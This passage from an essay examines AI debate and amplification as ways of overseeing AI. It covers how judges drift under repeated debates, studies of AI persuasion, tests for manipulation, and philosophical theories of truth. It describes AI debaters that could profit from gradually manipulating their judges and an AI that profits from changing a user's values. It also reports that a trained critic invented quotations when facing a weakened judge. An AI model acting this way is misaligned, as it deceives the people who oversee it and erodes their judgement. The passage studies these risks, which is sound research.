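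Researchers study similar loops under the name performative prediction, in which using a model changes the data it later learns from. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a stable model as one that stays the same when developers retrain it on the data it has influenced. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) applies this idea to reward models, though there the AI's answers change, not the people who rate them. The standard proofs that retraining settles down require the data to respond only weakly to the model, according to *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026). *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (Kabra and Patel, 2024) shows that simple retraining can give worse results than another method, even when the data change in simple ways. The judges in the care example also reach a stable point, but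 its stability is no evidence that B is better for families.

### A mistake or a lasting change?

A judge who misreads a price list makes an error in one verdict and may read the next list correctly. The rhetorical tricks discussed earlier could also have a temporary effect. A lasting change to the judge's beliefs, standards or values affects later verdicts too. For example, a judge might come to believe that care agencies often cancel visits, start to demand written evidence for every benefit, or begin to care less about loneliness.

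In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) track a person's beliefs about the world separately from their preferences, which they divide into short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. The distinction is useful because a judge can correct a false belief about cancelled visits by checking the agency's records, but a new tendency to demand written evidence is harder to spot and would affect debates on every subject.

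In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a study of 400 people, one conversation with an AI moderately increased intellectual humility compared with a control group, and the difference was virtually the same 14 days later. Greater humility would probably improve a judge, but the result suggests that a conversation can change how people approach questions in general.

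### Judges with firm beliefs

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged whether claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. They gave an initial verdict, questioned two GPT-4o debaters over three rounds, and then gave a final verdict. In other sessions they questioned a single consultant instead.

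Debate raised overall accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. The results for judges with mainstream views show where debate's advantage came from.

| Verdicts of judges with mainstream views | Debate (232 sessions) | Consultancy (227 sessions) |
|---|---|---|
| Right beforehand | 64.2% | 63.4% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 15.5% | 15.4% |
| Changed from right to wrong | 8.6% | 22.9% |
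| Right afterwards | 71.1% | 55.9% |

Debate and consultancy corrected almost the same share of verdicts, but debate made far fewer correct verdicts wrong. Even so, about one in seven verdicts that were right before a debate were wrong after it. Among the sceptics, the two methods changed verdicts in similar ways, and debate's 4.7-point advantage in final accuracy could be due to chance.

Even when judges in either group began at least 70% confident, debate reversed 33.3% of their wrong answers and 13.1% of their right ones.

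These figures give some reason to hope that repeated debates would improve judges. If judges with mainstream views heard the same claims debated repeatedly, and each debate changed their minds at the rates in the table, the share of right verdicts would settle near 76%, compared with about 54% for consultancy. In practice, a second debate on the same claim would probably change fewer minds than the first. The debaters also had reliable sources and had not been trained to win. Each judge took part in about nine debates and gave a final verdict immediately after each one, so we can't tell whether the new beliefs lasted.

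### How long does persuasion last?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured persuasion without an opponent. AI systems and people tried to change British participants' views on policy questions. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale compared with a neutral chat, and AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching from the AI that had beaten them did not close the gap. The AI lost its advantage only when the researchers limited it to human typing speeds and message lengths.

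The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Participants were very poor at noticing when a persuader had made things up. In a debate, an opponent can point out false claims, and word limits like those Kenton and colleagues set for their critic restrict how many claims a debater can make. Even with human limits, however, the AI was about as persuasive as the coached debaters.

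Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In an earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month.

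A professional judge might hear hundreds of debates on similar questions. If each left a 1.9-point change in the same direction, and the changes added up, eight debates would move the judge by about 15 points. Later debates might add much less, and the two sides' effects might cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues leave the effect of repeated conversations to future research.

No published study appears to have followed the same people through months of judging AI debates. The closest evidence comes from *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), in which people judged true and false information before, during and after conversations with an AI over four weeks. The AI helped them during the conversations. But when they worked alone later in the same session, their accuracy fell by about 7.7 percentage points a week over the study. Their accuracy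 at the start of each session fell by only about 3.5 points a week, so they seem to have partly recovered between sessions. The paper suggests that short-term dependence on the AI or tiredness caused some of the decline. The AI was trying to correct people's mistakes, so even well-intentioned help may leave judges less able to work alone.

### Learning or manipulation?

A lasting change can make a judge better or worse, and the vote count doesn't show which. In the care example, the count is 45 whatever the reason the judges moved from A to B. Suppose they moved because debates taught them that agencies cancel a third of the extra visits. If agencies do, the new verdicts serve families better than the old ones did. But if the judges moved because they had heard hundreds of polished arguments about money and had stopped imagining what it is like to live alone, the new verdicts are worse.

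The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. In rational persuasion, honest and rational arguments lead people to new beliefs that they authentically endorse. The report adds that researchers disagree about where to draw the line between the two.

One possible test is whether people endorse the change later. Regret is a useful warning, but approval is weaker evidence because the AI's influence may have produced it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want an AI to show him conspiracy theories. If the AI shows them to him anyway, he comes to believe them and is glad that it did. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) points out that an AI could even change people's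 views about what counts as manipulation, so that they approve of methods they would once have rejected. Kanwal and Tran include later endorsement among their requirements for an AI, but they also want limits on manipulation.

Another test is whether the order of the arguments matters. Developers could show two groups of judges the same debates in opposite orders. If one group ends up favouring A and the other B, the content of the debates can't fully explain their views. With 50 judges in each group, chance alone would produce a gap of 20 percentage points or more about one time in twenty, so detecting small effects would require many more judges. Order can also matter for good reasons. A judge who learns how to read a clinical trial before hearing a medical debate may get more from it than one who learns afterwards. The test could also miss the effects of flattery, which may work in any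 order.

Developers could also tell judges how the debaters had persuaded them and see whether they keep their new belief. They might explain that training had favoured one phrase because it won verdicts, or that a debater had made 37 claims, far too many for anyone to check. If the judges then abandon the belief, it probably depended on their not knowing how they had been persuaded. But judges who hear that a debater was rewarded for persuasion may also reject a sound argument.

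People can also keep a belief for bad reasons after learning how they were influenced. An advertisement repeated every day, for example, can influence people who know its purpose. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) treats secrecy as a common feature of manipulation but doesn't claim that all manipulation is secret or that all secret influence is manipulative.

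None of these tests is enough alone. They are more informative alongside checks on whether the judge's new beliefs are true and whether the judge could question the debaters, consult other sources and stop. Debate does fairly well at letting judges ask questions, at least in formats like the one Rahman and colleagues used. It does less well if judges depend on the debaters for almost everything they know about a subject.

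### Which version of a person should count?

Carroll and colleagues model cases like Bob's mathematically. At each step the AI takes an action, which can change both the world and the person's state of mind, θ. Each state of mind has its own reward function, R_θ, so the same action can be bad by a person's old standards and good by their new ones.

By Bob's original standards, the first conspiracy theory is worth −100. By his new standards, each later one is worth +100. If we count inaction as 0 and score each step by Bob's standards at the time, three conspiracy theories give

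−100 + 100 + 100 = 100,

so the AI does best by converting him. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases in which a person can change only once and can't change back. If the changed person would give a sufficiently higher average reward in the long run, an AI that plans far enough ahead has an incentive to change them.

One paper compares eight ways of deciding whose standards count. Several of them correspond to ways of choosing a judge, though the paper isn't about debate.

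| Standards that count | Equivalent in debate | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The person's at each step | Current judges give the verdicts | It can pay to change the judges |
| The person's original ones | A judge who never changes | Early mistakes become permanent |
| The person's final ones | Judges reassess old debates a year later | Any influence that ends in approval earns reward |
| All the person's possible ones | An answer must satisfy both old and new judges | Often only inaction qualifies |

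Ordinary debate training rewards a debater only for the current verdict, so the debater gains nothing by making judges easier to persuade in later debates. It could gain from this if training added up its results over many debates with the same judge. The debater might lose a point by losing one debate, but if that loss raised its chance of winning each of the next 30 by five percentage points, it would gain an average of 1.5 points over those 30 debates.

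Counting only the current verdict removes that incentive, but it doesn't stop judges from changing. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which attracts a click now but makes the user trust the system less later. A system that considers only the next click will choose clickbait. Similarly, a debater may win today by making the judge impatient with benefits that nobody can measure, and the judge may remain impatient with them afterward.

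The last option in the table comes from ParetoUD, a rule that Carroll and colleagues propose. It allows a policy only if that policy is at least as good as inaction by the standards of every state of mind the person could reach. Kanwal and Tran object that inaction always passes this test, so following the rule would often mean doing nothing. However, the rule ranks a policy above inaction if it is better by some of these standards and worse by none. For the care question, judges who favour A and judges who favour B might both prefer a clear list of options to silence, but they would be less likely to agree on a firm recommendation.

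Kanwal and Tran suggest a less strict approach, in which an AI tries to improve a person's estimated well-being within limits on how it may change them. They also distinguish the AI's actions from how designers set up the interaction. In debate, designers decide how many debates each judge hears and how long the speeches are, and these choices may affect judges as much as the arguments do. But Kanwal and Tran's proposal is a sketch, and it requires estimates of preferences that nobody can observe directly. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the problem from one person to a population and accounts for social connections and differences between people. This is closer to a team of judges who talk to each other and follow the same guidelines.

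### Frozen judges and fresh judges

Developers can prevent drift by using an AI judge that they never update, as Kenton and colleagues did. But such a judge keeps its errors, so debaters have unlimited time to find them. It also can't learn from a new medical trial unless a debater mentions it, and it applies old standards even after society has good reasons to change them. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in values nor prevent legitimate ones. Never updating the judge may reduce the first risk, but it increases the second.

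Earlier debates can change a judge that remembers them, even if developers never update the model. In *Persuasion Propagation* (2026), attempts to persuade GPT and Mistral models made them more likely to change their stance and keep the new one through eight unrelated exchanges. Llama models often changed their stance without any persuasion. Developers can avoid this by clearing the judge's memory after every debate, which they can't do with human judges.

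Developers can instead replace the judges. In the care example, suppose they replace a tenth of the judges each month with newcomers, 60% of whom favour A. The number who favour A then settles near 48 instead of 29, so a majority still favours B. Replacing a quarter each month keeps the number near 55, but the average judge serves for only about four months.

New judges lack experience. A judge who has heard 500 debates about care may recognise a misleading presentation of agency fees that might fool a newcomer. If newcomers always do the judging, training will favour tricks that work on beginners. Replacing judges also discards what they have learned. If the original judges moved to B because they had discovered how often agencies cancel visits, the newcomers will repeat the mistake those judges had corrected. The AI may also have influenced the newcomers already, since many of them could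 use the same assistant at home.

Using both experienced and new judges would make drift easier to detect. Developers could add newcomers regularly and give both groups the same debates. They could also include a few debates from the first month among the current ones, with the names and figures changed. If experienced judges now decide these differently than they first did, and newcomers reach the original verdicts, the experienced judges have probably changed. Someone would still have to investigate whether they had learned something.

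### The people inside amplification

The people in amplification could change in a similar way, although nobody is trying to win their verdicts. If the person H changes as well as the model, each round involves two updates:

Aₜ₊₁ = Amp(Hₜ, Aₜ) and Hₜ₊₁ = G(Hₜ, Aₜ),

where G is the effect of working with the model. The original definition of HCH keeps H the same throughout.

Suppose people in the early rounds divide questions about care into cost, safety and reliability. The model learns this division and begins to suggest it. Busy people accept it, and after a few months they no longer think to ask about companionship. The next model learns from their answers and leaves companionship out too.

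The idealised tree avoids this gradual change because everyone in it starts each question in the same condition. But that fixes H's knowledge and values as those of a particular person on a particular day. In practice, developers could use a new person for each question, as Ought proposes for long conversations. The newcomers would still need instructions, and if experienced workers wrote them, the instructions could also omit the question about company.

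As a simple precaution, developers could have people divide some questions before seeing the model's suggestions. They could then compare these divisions with those from the first month and those made by people who have never used the model. If only the regular users have stopped asking about company, the model's suggestions are the likely cause.

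## Is an answer true because it survives debate?

An answer that wins a debate can lose later if the judges change. Training follows the verdict both times, but few people would say that the truth had changed. Some philosophers have tied truth to what people would agree on, and their theories suggest that winning a debate makes an answer right. The definition reading doesn't need this claim. But each theory includes conditions that agreement must meet to count as truth, and we can check whether debate meets them.

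### Inquiry with no last turn

The American philosopher Charles Peirce (1878), in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear*, defined truth as the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". By "fated" he meant only that agreement is sure to happen. His model was science, where one person can work out the speed of light from the eclipses of Jupiter's moons and another from an experiment on Earth. Their first results may differ, but Peirce expected them to move towards the same value as both methods improved.

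Peirce didn't think agreement alone made a belief true. He accepted that human stubbornness might lead everyone to hold an arbitrary belief for as long as the species lasts. The belief still wouldn't be true, because investigation carried far enough would lead to a different one, even if another species had to finish the work. Truth therefore doesn't depend on what "any finite number of men" think.

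A debate has a finite number of judges, often one, and a last turn, so its verdict is at best a prediction of where a much longer inquiry would end. That prediction may be good if the debaters are skilled. But the measurements of light made by Peirce's scientists converge because each scientist keeps observing it. Unless somebody in a debate can look something up or run a test, the debaters can only argue about what they already know.

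Wright (2000) points out in *Truth as Sort of Epistemic* that most modern philosophers read Peirce more loosely, taking the truth to be what investigators would agree on if they could take inquiry to an ideal limit, whether or not they ever do. This version is closer to debate, since a trained assistant's answer is at best one that would have won a debate.

### Agreement without pressure

Peirce's conditions are mostly about how long people investigate, while the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas was more concerned with how they treat each other. In the early 1970s he linked truth to the consensus people would reach in an "ideal speech situation". He later presented its conditions as assumptions people must make when they argue seriously, even though real discussions rarely meet them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* lists the four conditions he considered most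 important.

| Habermas's condition | In a typical debate |
|---|---|
| Nobody who could make a relevant contribution is left out | Two debaters speak, and the people whom the answer affects usually don't |
| Everyone has an equal voice | The debaters may have equal turns, but only the judge decides |
| People say what they honestly think, without deceiving others or themselves | The debaters say what they expect to win |
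| Nothing in the process coerces anyone | The judge is free to choose, but rewards shape everything the debaters say |

The third condition causes the most trouble. Habermas distinguished communicative action, in which people try to agree on what is reasonable, from strategic action, in which they use each other's wishes and fears to get what they want. A debater treats the judge strategically by design. If the opponent makes a convincing point, the debater has no reason to concede it unless doing so helps it win.

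*Habermas' consensus theory of truth*, a set of teaching slides, notes that Habermas's discussions don't start from fixed premises, so they have no determinate outcome and it makes no sense to look for a winning strategy. The proofs about debate, by contrast, depend on winning strategies.

### Can rivals look for the truth?

A defender of debate can reply that courts and laboratories also rely on rivalry. Defence lawyers are paid to argue one side, and scientists enjoy proving each other wrong, yet people still find things out in both. In an essay on the philosopher Richard Rorty in *On the Pragmatics of Communication*, Habermas (1998) writes that argument "takes the form of a competition for the better arguments" and that this competition serves a cooperative search for truth. His conditions rule out deception and pressure but allow participants to try to win.

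In a trial, the lawyers don't have to be looking for the truth as long as the judge and jury are and the rules restrain the lawyers. Lawyers may not knowingly present false evidence, witnesses can go to prison for lying, and a convicted defendant can appeal. Science has looser rules but no final verdict, so a researcher who loses an argument can return ten years later with better data.

Debate could work the way a court does, with the judge and the people who write the rules doing the cooperative part. Its rules are still weaker than those for lawyers, who could lose the right to practise for inventing quotations. The critic that Kenton and colleagues trained invented quotations when it faced a weakened judge.

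Peirce was wary of people who argue to win. He complained that medieval philosophers each picked an unoccupied position, dug in and attacked the others from it. He wrote that for Abelard the truth was "simply his particular stronghold". He thought Socrates would have been delighted to lose an argument, because he would have learned from it. A debater trained on a judge's verdicts is much more like Abelard than Socrates, so the judge has to do the learning.

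The comparison with courts is a fair defence of debate as a source of evidence, but not of the bold claim.

### Why Habermas changed his mind

Habermas eventually stopped defining truth as consensus. One objection that convinced him was that a final consensus would be a strange goal, because it would leave nobody with anything more to discuss. Another was that debate conditions perfect enough to rule out error have no connection with anything people can do, while under conditions people can meet, they can still be wrong.

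The claim that surviving debate makes an answer true faces the same dilemma. If "true" means "would win before a judge who never errs, between debaters who know everything", no training run can use that standard. If it means "would win before this judge, in six turns", developers can train on it, but it falsely implies that the handwritten 4s the judge mistook for 9s in the 2018 experiment were 9s.

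Habermas still thought that a true statement would withstand every attempt to refute it in a sufficiently open and rational discussion. But he added that "this does not mean that it is also true for this reason". The statement is true because the world is as it describes, and people find this out through argument.

He also explained that people may reasonably stop arguing once they have weighed all the relevant information and run out of objections. They can then go back to relying on the belief, as people do when they cross a bridge or agree to an operation. If the belief then fails in practice, they have a reason to start arguing again. Debate training includes the arguing, but the basic method provides no feedback on what happened when somebody followed the advice.

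### Good conditions for judging

Hilary Putnam, an American philosopher, proposed in 1981 that a statement is true if people would be justified in accepting it under ideal conditions. He compared these conditions to the frictionless surfaces of physics, which nobody can build but which help explain real surfaces. Wright recounts that many readers took him to mean one perfect state of knowledge in which every question has an answer. Putnam replied that he had never believed in such a state, and that what counts as good conditions depends on the question.

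His example was the statement that there is a chair in his study. Someone who looks around the study in good light, with working eyes and a clear head, is in a very good position to judge it. Suppose instead that a judge who can't see the study hears a debate about it. One debater has a receipt for a chair, and the other has a photograph of the room from last week with no chair in it. The judge may decide sensibly, but more turns of debate won't let the judge look inside the study.

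By Putnam's standard, a verdict counts for more on some subjects than on others. A judge who reads a disputed step of a proof is in close to the best position anyone could have to assess it, but someone has to inspect a roof to find out whether it leaks. The full judgement procedure, M(H), doesn't remove this difference, because the person answering the small questions may be badly placed to judge any of them. A judgement gap can therefore remain even if truth is tied to justification.

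Wright also requires that we be able to say what the good conditions are. If we define them only as "whatever it takes to get the answer right", the theory is empty, because anyone can agree that people who are in a position to be right will be right. The claim that debate works with a judge good enough to recognise the truth is empty for the same reason. A useful claim would describe the judge in other terms, such as someone who has slept, has the documents and has passed a test on the subject.

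Wright's own contribution to this family of theories is superassertibility. Roughly, a statement is superassertible if someone can have good grounds for it, and some of those grounds would survive any amount of further scrutiny and new information. Winning a debate is a weaker test. A winning answer has survived the objections that one opponent raised in the time allowed. Even between perfect debaters, it has survived only the objections available at the time. If a medical trial published next year would overturn the answer, it isn't superassertible, even if it won the debate.

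Some statements seem to pass this test without being true. Wright (1994), in *Realism Pure and Simple*, discusses George Eliot's novel *Middlemarch*. Readers have excellent grounds for saying that Dorothea Brooke married Edward Casaubon, and rereading the novel will not undermine them. But Wright proposes that such statements are true only if the town and its people really existed, which they didn't. Similarly, if the judge of a debate settles every dispute from an official handbook, an answer can survive every objection the judge will consider and still be wrong because the handbook is wrong.

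### Does it win because it is true?

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. Debate raises a similar question about whether an answer wins because it is true or is true because it wins.

Even if the true answer always won the debate, that wouldn't show whether winning makes an answer true or answers win because they are true, since both explanations predict the same result. The mathematical results on debate establish that, under their assumptions, the winning answer matches M(H), but not which fact explains the other.

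Imagining a different judge helps show whether a debate's verdict is part of what makes an answer right. An honest debater can show that 8,633 isn't prime by multiplying 89 by 97, and the judge then rules correctly because the number has those factors. A judge who can't multiply might rule the other way, but 8,633 still wouldn't be prime. Suppose, however, that a book club hears a debate about what to read next and chooses a long novel. With different members, a different book might well be the right choice, because the members' verdict is at least part of what makes the choice right.

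### Evidence that no longer exists

Theories that tie truth to inquiry have trouble with facts that left no trace. Peirce raised this objection himself, mentioning the lost books of the ancients and other "buried secrets". He replied that we are not entitled to assume that any clear question would stay unanswered if investigation went far enough, and noted that a few years earlier nobody would have expected to learn what the stars are made of. This hope is reasonable for science but harder to share about an unrecorded conversation from 1850.

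In 1892 somebody killed Lizzie Borden's father and stepmother with an axe in Massachusetts. A jury acquitted her, and people still argue about whether she did it. By 1994 Putnam had stopped defending his earlier theory, and he used this case to explain why. The claim that Borden killed them may be true even if nobody can ever establish it, and if it is true, that is simply because she killed them.

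Wright thinks a moderate version of the earlier theory can account for this case. A witness in the house was in the best position to judge the claim, and the theory doesn't require that anyone can still take that position. However, this defence doesn't help a debate held today, because the debaters have only the evidence that survived.

A tenant might ask whether a landlord agreed to a lower rent during a phone call that nobody recorded. If the judge must choose between yes and no, the verdict will show which answer has more support, but not what the landlord said. The more accurate answer is that the remaining evidence can't settle the question, and a debater can win with that answer only if the rules allow it.

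### Statements that a debate would change

Another problem with defining a statement as true if and only if it would win a debate is that holding the debate might change whether the statement is true. Suppose a family has never discussed moving their mother into a care home. If two AIs debated in front of the family whether this was so, the family would then have discussed the move, and the claim that they never had would lose. The definition therefore counts the claim as false now, even though it is true.

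In 1982, the philosopher Alvin Plantinga found an even odder consequence of theories like Peirce's, and we can restate his argument for debate. Let Q be the statement that perfect debates on every question have taken place, and suppose that, necessarily, a statement is true if and only if it would win if Q were true.

1. Imagine that Q held but lost its own debate. Q would then be true, since it held, and so by the definition it would have won. That is a contradiction, so Q can't hold and lose.
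2. It follows that if Q held, Q would win.
3. But by the definition, that is all it takes for Q to be true. So the perfect debates have already taken place.

They plainly haven't, so something is wrong with the definition.

Frederic Fitch's argument, published in 1963, concerns truths that nobody ever learns. Suppose the number of leaves on a certain tree this morning was even, and nobody will ever know it. Call both claims together S. To know S, someone would have to know that the number was even, and then the second half of S would be false. So nobody can know S, although it is true. If every truth can be known, then no statement like S can be true, which means that every truth is known by somebody at some time.

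Alice can't win a debate with S, even if S is true when the debate starts. If she gives the judge good reason to believe that the number was even, Bob can point out that somebody now has good reason to believe it, which makes S false.

Wright proposes a repair that deals with all three cases. It replaces the outright definition of truth with a conditional: if people assessed a statement under good conditions, then it would be true if and only if they believed it. This principle holds for S because, if people assessed S under good conditions, S would be false and they wouldn't believe it.

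However, the repaired principle covers only what would be true once the assessment had taken place, and a trained assistant answers without a debate. We can therefore apply the principle to the assistant's answers only where a debate would not have changed the facts. A debate would not change the price of a boiler, but it might change a family's preferences. Suppose a family would rather save £3,000 a year on care, and an hour of argument would make them value their mother's company more. "They prefer the saving" is true of them today but would lose a debate that they judged.

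Few users will ask about uncounted leaves, so Fitch's argument does little practical harm. The point about preferences matters much more for advice.

### Advice from a better-informed self

Amplification suggests a parallel claim about what is good for a person. In the 1980s the philosopher Peter Railton argued that a person's good is what they would want their actual self to want if they were fully and vividly informed and made no errors in reasoning. In his example, a traveller, Lonnie, feels ill and longs for milk, but he is dehydrated and milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the real Lonnie to want clear fluids. Philosophers call such accounts ideal-adviser theories.

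HCH, the tree of assisted humans, would probably advise Lonnie well, since somebody in the tree could ask what causes his symptoms. But Railton's adviser is the advised person with better information, while the person in the tree is usually someone other than the user. Even if everyone in the tree were a copy of the user, two well-known objections to ideal advisers would still apply.

David Sobel argued that full information would have to include what it is like to live each of the lives open to someone. Some of those experiences exclude others. A person who has spent years in a large city can't go on to experience growing up in a closed religious community with no idea of any alternative. Assigning each life to a different copy in a tree would not give anyone full information in this sense, because the copies have only a short time to imagine the lives and can only send back reports, and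 the person who compares the reports has lived none of them. Sobel also worried that an adviser who had known far better lives might see the ordinary person's life much as we would see our own after severe brain damage, and conclude that the person would be better off dead.

Connie Rosati questioned whether a fully informed version of a person would still speak for that person. So much information might change someone's character so much that the original person has no reason to accept the new one's opinion. HCH does better here because everyone in the tree is still an ordinary human being, but an ordinary human being with fifteen minutes is far from fully informed.

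Joe Carlsmith's 2021 essay on the limits of idealised values argues that the many ways of idealising a person may lead to different values. If nothing beyond the person's own attitudes makes one idealisation correct, more information won't settle the choice, and the person may at some point have to decide which to trust. HCH requires the same kind of decision about its depth and time limits. Suppose a tree with three levels advises someone to take a job abroad, and a tree with ten levels advises them to stay near their parents. If the deeper tree found a mistake in the salary figures, its answer is better. If it only weighed family differently, we would need another reason to call its answer the person's real interest.

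### Where agreement can settle a question

Habermas stopped defining truth as consensus but kept that definition for moral rightness. Rorty (2003) explains why in *Truth and Justification*, a review of Habermas's book of the same name. Habermas thinks a factual claim refers to something that exists regardless of how well anyone justifies the claim, while a moral rule has nothing comparable to refer to. In his view, a moral rule's validity consists in the agreement that everyone affected could reach.

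Rorty doubted that facts need this special treatment. He thought "true" differs from "justified" only in reminding us that what convinces one audience may not convince another. Habermas replied that this view leaves no reason to look for a wider audience. The digit experiment supports Habermas, because if the verdict alone had made an answer right, Irving and colleagues would have had no reason to suspect a fault in their rules.

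Debate as researchers run it also falls short of Habermas's standard for moral questions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wants a real discussion among those affected that seeks their agreement as well as their opinions. When a paid judge decides what a daughter owes her mother, neither woman has agreed to the answer. Habermas accepts that such a discussion is sometimes impossible, as when the decision is about a patient in a coma, but the justification is then only partial.

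The claim that an answer is true because it survives debate is most plausible when the judges are the people who will live with the answer. Suppose the residents of a block of flats want a rule for their shared laundry room. One AI argues for a booking sheet, another argues for first come, first served, and all the residents judge. If they all have the facts right and accept the booking sheet after hearing the objections, it is hard to say what would make another rule right.

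Some personal choices are similar. The encyclopedia gives the example of Tom, who is thinking of a career in medicine. He only has to show that becoming a doctor makes sense given his background, talents and wishes, not that everyone should become one. His own verdict after a good debate has an authority that a stranger's lacks, although he can still be wrong about his talents.

The claim is least plausible for questions of fact, including the factual parts of questions like these. The residents could hear every objection to a third machine in the laundry room, reject them all and vote unanimously for it, and the machine could still overload the circuit.
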